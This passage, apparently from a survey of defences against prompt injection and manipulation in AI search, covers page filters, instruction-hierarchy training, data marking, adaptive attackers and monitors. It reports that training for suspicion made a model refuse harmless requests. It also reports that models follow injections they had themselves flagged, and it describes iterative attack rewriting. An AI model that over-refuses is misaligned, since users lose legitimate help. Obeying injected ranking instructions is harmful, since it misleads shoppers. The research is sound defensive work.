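This differs from an injection in a retrieved page because the instruction reaches the model as the user's own request, so training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help. An instruction on the Tarnbrook page could influence the answer for anyone whose search retrieves the page, but only while the page is in the context. A planted memory affects only the person who clicked, but it could influence answers to that person's questions about kettles for months, even if no search retrieves the Tarnbrook page again.

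Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, not criminal groups. Free tools for making such buttons were available. Microsoft looked at links in email traffic, so its count does not show how many websites have the buttons.

Microsoft published no success rate. It said results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The evidence shows that companies are trying to plant these memories, but not how often a planted memory has changed which sources or products an assistant put first.

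## Defences and how well they work

An operator can counter an injection before the page enters the model's context, while the model reads the page, or after the model has drafted an answer. A defence's effect on honest pages matters as much as how many injections it catches, because nearly all web pages are honest, and wrongly dropping even a small share of them can harm a search service more than the stopped injections would have.

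### Screening pages for instructions

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, published in November, tested a filter between the search and the answering model. It gives each of the top 100 retrieved pages a risk score,

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

where r is the page's relevance to the query, a measures signs of search spam, such as a title packed with the query's words, and i measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The filter learns b and the β values from examples, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let the same warning sign count differently on a highly relevant page and on a marginal one.

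Suppose the Tarnbrook page ranks third for a question about hard water. If its risk score exceeds a fixed threshold, the filter skips it and moves each page below it up one place, so the page that ranked eleventh enters the top ten.

The test used 300 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts. For each query, the team planted a page with an injected instruction, using four techniques familiar from search spam. The planted page reached the top ten in 85 to 94 percent of cases without the filter, depending on the search method, and in 14 to 16 percent with it.

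The filter had little effect on ordinary search. On a clean copy of the collection, nDCG@10 fell by at most 0.0018, from 0.6602 to 0.6584. The filter wrongly removed 0.59 to 0.65 percent of clean results, slightly more than the 0.5 percent the team had allowed when setting the threshold. Zhou and colleagues warn that such an average can be low even if the filter repeatedly removes one publisher's pages.

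Combining signals seems to work better than screening for one alone. Screening only for spam kept out about as many planted pages as the combination did, but lowered clean nDCG@10 by 0.11. Screening only for instructions lowered it little, but let through 42 percent of the planted pages. These comparisons are rough because the versions ran at different false-alarm rates.

Zhou and colleagues say they did not test attackers who adapt to the filter. They finalized all the planted pages before the final test, and they had used all four kinds of page to develop the filter. Instructions that resembled ordinary writing got past the filter more often, about half the time in the worst category.

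The experiment also measured only whether a page reached the context. In a follow-up with two small models and 104 attacked cases, the team could not confirm that either model had carried out an injected task, even without the filter. The follow-up therefore can't show how much the filter reduces successful attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a larger test that used injections from real websites. The team built 32,187 pairs of pages around injections that a browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and added 6,488 pairs from an earlier benchmark. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't score well just by learning which kinds of page tend to carry injections.

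GPT-6 Astra had the best overall scores among the general models. It missed 3 or 4 percent of the injections but wrongly flagged 14 to 15 percent of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 20 to 23 percent of the injections and wrongly flagged 4 to 5 percent of the clean pages. A much smaller model that the team trained on the pairs did better than both on HTML source, missing 2 percent of the injections and wrongly flagging 1.4 percent of the clean pages. Its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4 percent when the same pages were in Markdown, a simplified text format.

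Even a false-positive rate of 1.4 percent produces mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 of every million pages in Common Crawl. Among a million such pages, the small detector would probably catch all 8 but also flag about 13,500 clean pages. If injections were a hundred times as common on the pages that shoppers' searches retrieve, about 94 percent of the flagged pages would still be clean.

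### Screening pages for persuasion

A filter that looks for instructions won't stop a fake review. *SCI-Defense* (May 2026) looks for persuasive devices instead. A judge model scores each product description from 0 to 1 on each of five: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, the system flags a description when its highest score reaches about 0.8. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

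The group that built CORE also wrote the paper, and used CORE to produce 1,152 attacks on product listings and web passages. The attacked item reached the top three in 57 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent without an attack. SCI-Defense detected 90 percent of the step-by-step arguments and 96 percent of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved an item into the top three.

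With ten honest candidates per query, a 1.2 percent false-alarm rate means that about one list in nine would contain a wrongly flagged item, if the errors fell independently. Most of those items would not have ranked near the top anyway. The alternatives harm more honest sellers, as a comparison on 240 of the attacks showed:

| | Paraphrase every listing | Cut every listing to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
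|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The high detection rates partly reflect the attacks chosen. CORE's texts are long, and a filter that only counted characters caught 87 percent of the arguments and 80 percent of the reviews, with about the same rate of false alarms. Length doesn't fully explain the detection rates, since the judge could still distinguish attacks from honest texts of equal length. Shortening the attacks to an ordinary length made them much weaker, but the defence, at its normal setting, stopped few of those that still worked.

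The system also caught fewer attacks in web passages (50 percent of the arguments and 77 percent of the reviews) than in Amazon listings (98 and 100 percent). It generally misses texts that gain an advantage without openly arguing, much as each filter in *GEO-Bench* missed some kinds of rewrite. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged them, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. The team did not fully test the system against attackers who know the scoring rules, leaving that to future work.

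With the defence in place, attacked items reached the top three in 6.7 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when there was no attack. The defence therefore penalises manipulation as well as cancelling its benefit, which could discourage sellers from starting the contest that Nestaas and colleagues described. However, it penalises the item even when someone other than its owner wrote the manipulative text.

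### Demoting pages rewritten to attract citations

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) addresses rewrites that are even harder to detect. These rewrites keep the facts on the page and contain no commands, but change the presentation to suit what answering models tend to cite. The paper's defence system, GEO Defender, acts both before the page enters the context and while the model reads it.

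The first part retrains a reranker. Each training example contains an original page, a rewritten version of it and another honest page for the same query. The effect of training on page d is

r(d) = log(P_new(d) / P_old(d))

where P_old and P_new are the page's share of the reranker's preference among all the candidates, before and after training. A positive value means that training promoted the page. The procedure pushes r for both honest pages above r for the rewritten one. It also keeps the two honest values close together, so that the pages' order relative to each other changes little. The team needed only 36 examples.

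The second part adds rules for choosing sources to the answering model's prompt. A language model writes these rules by comparing cases in which the answering model avoided the rewritten page with cases in which it relied on that page or wrongly avoided honest pages. The answering model's weights don't change, so an operator can use this method with another company's model.

The test had 88 queries with ten pages each. Each of seven attack methods rewrote one page per query, for a total of 616 cases. The reranker passed five pages to the answering model, and an attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. The defence reduced the average success rate across five models from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated the rewritten page's influence on the answers at 36 out of 100 without the defence and 4 with it.

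The defence raised citations of the other pages from 88 to 94 percent of the number in answers written from unaltered pages. The judge also rated the defended answers almost equal in quality to those clean answers on average, with a small decline for GPT-5.5. The defence gave substantial protection even against the four of the seven rewriting methods that were not used to build it.

The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes:

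| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Influence on the answer (0–100) | Citations of honest pages, compared with clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 31 | 90% |
| Perplexity filter | 44% | 29 | 87% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36% | 21 | 72% |
| Retrained reranker only | 10% | 7 | 99% |
| Written guidance only | 10% | 5 | 78% |
| Both parts | 5% | 3 | 87% |

The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 cite fewer sources of every kind. The learned guidance, used alone, had a similar side effect but stopped far more attacks than the warning. The reranker preserved nearly all citations of honest pages, so an operator who mainly wants to keep those citations might prefer to use it alone and accept that 10 percent of attacks succeed.

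The experiment did not supply a baseline for the success rates, namely how often the answers cited the same pages before they were rewritten. Five of every ten pages were passed to the model, so a page picked at random would reach it half the time without any attack, and the undefended rewritten pages reached it in 56 percent of cases. A defence that exactly cancelled the effect of rewriting would return each page to its earlier citation rate, which was presumably well above 6 percent. Like SCI-Defense, GEO Defender probably leaves a rewritten page worse off than if nobody had changed it.

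That penalty may be reasonable for a cheat, but Li and colleagues observe that optimization and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ in intent. If the Tarnbrook firm measured limescale honestly and rewrote its page to present the figures clearly, a reranker trained this way might demote the page for the improvement. The test used ordinary search results as its honest pages, so it does not measure how many honestly optimized pages the defence would demote. It also included no attackers who had adapted to the defence.

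### Training the model to rank instructions by source

Every filter will miss some injected pages, so developers also try to make the model itself ignore the injected instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy that tells a model which instructions to follow when two conflict. OpenAI's current order puts its own system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools such as web search.

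Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper from March, define the rule with sets. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and Cᵢ the set that the next instruction allows. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

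This rule is harder to apply to an injection about ranking than to one that tells the model to reveal a secret, which directly conflicts with an instruction to keep it. Suppose the operator asks for a neutral, well-cited answer, the shopper asks for the best kettle for hard water, and a page tells the model to put the Tarnbrook first. Some neutral-sounding answers do put the Tarnbrook first, so the sets of acceptable answers overlap and, on a literal reading of the rule, the page's instruction stands. The conflict becomes clear only if the operator also forbids pages from influencing the ranking except through evidence.

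The training method relies on conflicts between instructions that a program can score. An attacker model writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the model being trained and revises it based on the result. A short program then checks whether the final reply followed the higher-priority instruction, for example by keeping a secret number out of the text. This works well for secrets and formats, but no simple program can check whether a search engine has listed eight kettles in the right order.

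Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. Its average score on 16 tests of instruction priority rose from 84 to 94 percent. Its score rose from 44 to 100 percent on an internal test of injections against AI agents, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Its performance in science and mathematics hardly changed. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent.

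Training a model to be suspicious can also make it refuse harmless requests. When the team left out the exercises that penalised needless refusals, robustness rose from 94 to 96 percent, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 77 to 61. In a search service, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore a useful page, such as a guide to descaling a kettle, because it contains imperative sentences.

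The team also paid 127 people to break the trained model, with a bonus for each success, and let them revise their attempts. The participants succeeded on 36 percent of their tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 12 percent against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. An automated attacker that learned from its results also succeeded increasingly often as it trained. The defensive training thus made attacks harder but did not prevent them all, at least for tasks such as protecting a password, and the team did not test attacks on the order of sources.

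### Marking retrieved text as data

An operator can also mark the retrieved pages so that the model can recognise them as outside material. The simplest method is to put each page between tags and tell the model to treat everything inside as information. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed stronger kinds of marking, which they called "spotlighting". David C of the National Cyber Security Centre cites this work and says that such marking makes injection harder and that even simple tags can help.

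Other researchers built the distinction between the operator's request and outside data into the model. Wu and colleagues (2024) added a learned signal to each token's numerical representation to mark the source of the text. StruQ (2025) trains a model on input that keeps the request separate from outside data. SecAlign (2025) trains a model to prefer replies that answer the real request over replies that obey the injected one.

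Marking can fail because a model may give more weight to a passage's style than to its label, as the role-tag experiments of Ye and colleagues showed. Warnings in the prompt have also had mixed results. The injection that Sun and colleagues tested often worked despite a warning. Their correction to the models' attention reduced its success but also changed many choices on clean prompts. In Li and colleagues' test, which involved no injected instructions, a warning lowered the average success rate only from 50 to 47 percent. Bagga and colleagues got much better results when they warned newer models about manipulated listings. Telling a model that text is untrusted evidently affects some models much more than others, so an operator would have to test the wording on each model.

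A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues had models classify pages and, separately, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74 percent of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2 percent. An operator might therefore gain more from a separate detector that removes flagged pages than from telling the answering model to be careful.

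### When attackers adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail when someone revises them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that demonstrated this, and Chen's team ran its own test on seven AI agents. A program first tried each injection as it had appeared on the web. If that failed, a language model rewrote the injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

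| Agent's model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded after revision | After revision: goal was to change the answer | After revision: goal was to change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
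| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The low rates in the first column agree with Khodayari and colleagues' finding that models seldom follow injections from the public web. The second column shows that this is in good part because those injections are poorly suited to the models that read them. All seven models also followed injections more often when the attacker only needed to change the answer. Reordering sources is one such change, although the test covered many goals and did not isolate ranking.

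The Tarnbrook firm would have fewer advantages than this attacker, which could reset the agent, study its behaviour and try again immediately. The firm could test its page on a similar model, as Pfrommer and colleagues did before targeting Perplexity, but its injection would then have to work on a different system and against competing pages it had not seen. The revised rates are therefore a better measure of how well the models can resist the stronger attacker than of how often injections would succeed in search results.

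### Checking the finished answer

The final defence is to check the model's answer after it has been drafted. In Guo and colleagues' test with paid attackers, a second copy of the trained model read the whole conversation and checked whether the reply followed the order of priority. This reduced the attackers' success rate from 12 to 7 percent. On fixed sets of attacks, similar additions helped the original model but slightly reduced its ability. They reduced the trained model's ability more and brought little benefit because it was already robust, and some made it less robust.

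A monitor of this kind can catch a leaked password because it is given both the rule and the secret. To catch a manipulated ranking, it would need the answer that would have been generated without the manipulation. Li and colleagues could generate that answer because they kept the original version of every page they rewrote. A search service normally has only the page as it found it. An older copy may already contain the injection, since Khodayari and colleagues found that many injections had been online for at least a year.

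Even with a clean page, the operator would have to compare averages over many answers, as Pfrommer and colleagues did, and doing this for every query would take a lot of computation.

RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model respond to each retrieved passage separately and then combines the responses, so that one bad passage can't influence how the model reads the others. This suits questions with a single factual answer, but it is harder to apply to a comparison of eight kettles when each page describes only one, because the model has to read the pages together to compare them.

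### What companies and official guidance say

Search companies also rely on rules for website owners. Microsoft added prompt injection to the rules for its search engine, Bing, in mid-2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported that a site that tries to inject prompts into Bing's language models risks demotion or removal from the results. Microsoft revised the guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that they now describe how content appears in Microsoft's Copilot assistant as well as in ordinary search. Search Engine Journal reports that the new version has a separate section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. The rule on keyword stuffing now also covers text written to trigger citations or AI responses.

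Google's spam policies also cover its AI answers. Google enforces them with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google prohibits hidden text, such as white text on a white background, if its only purpose is to manipulate search engines, but allows text in collapsed menus and text meant only for screen readers. A filter that deleted everything a visitor can't immediately see would therefore remove legitimate content, including text that blind readers depend on.

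These rules could deter established businesses, which have a lot to lose if their sites disappear from search results. They are less effective against someone who can abandon a site and start another, or who adds text to somebody else's page. They also apply only to the companies' own services and do not show how many violations go undetected.

AI laboratories have written more about prompt injection against agents that act for users than about its effect on the order of sources. OpenAI calls prompt injection one of the most significant risks it defends against in the agent mode of its Atlas browser, and says it was building defences long before the launch. In the same post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, the company compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

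David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly concludes that detection, training and data marking can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction, and against any product whose makers claim it stops prompt injection.

David C's main advice is to limit what a system can do after it has read outside text. An assistant that has just opened a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. Ordinary software can enforce this limit even when the model has been misled. The limit gives much less protection against manipulated rankings, because a search assistant that can't send messages or spend money still has to choose which product to name first. He also recommends keeping detailed records of what a model receives and produces, since attackers usually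 need several attempts and the failed ones may expose them. He writes that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
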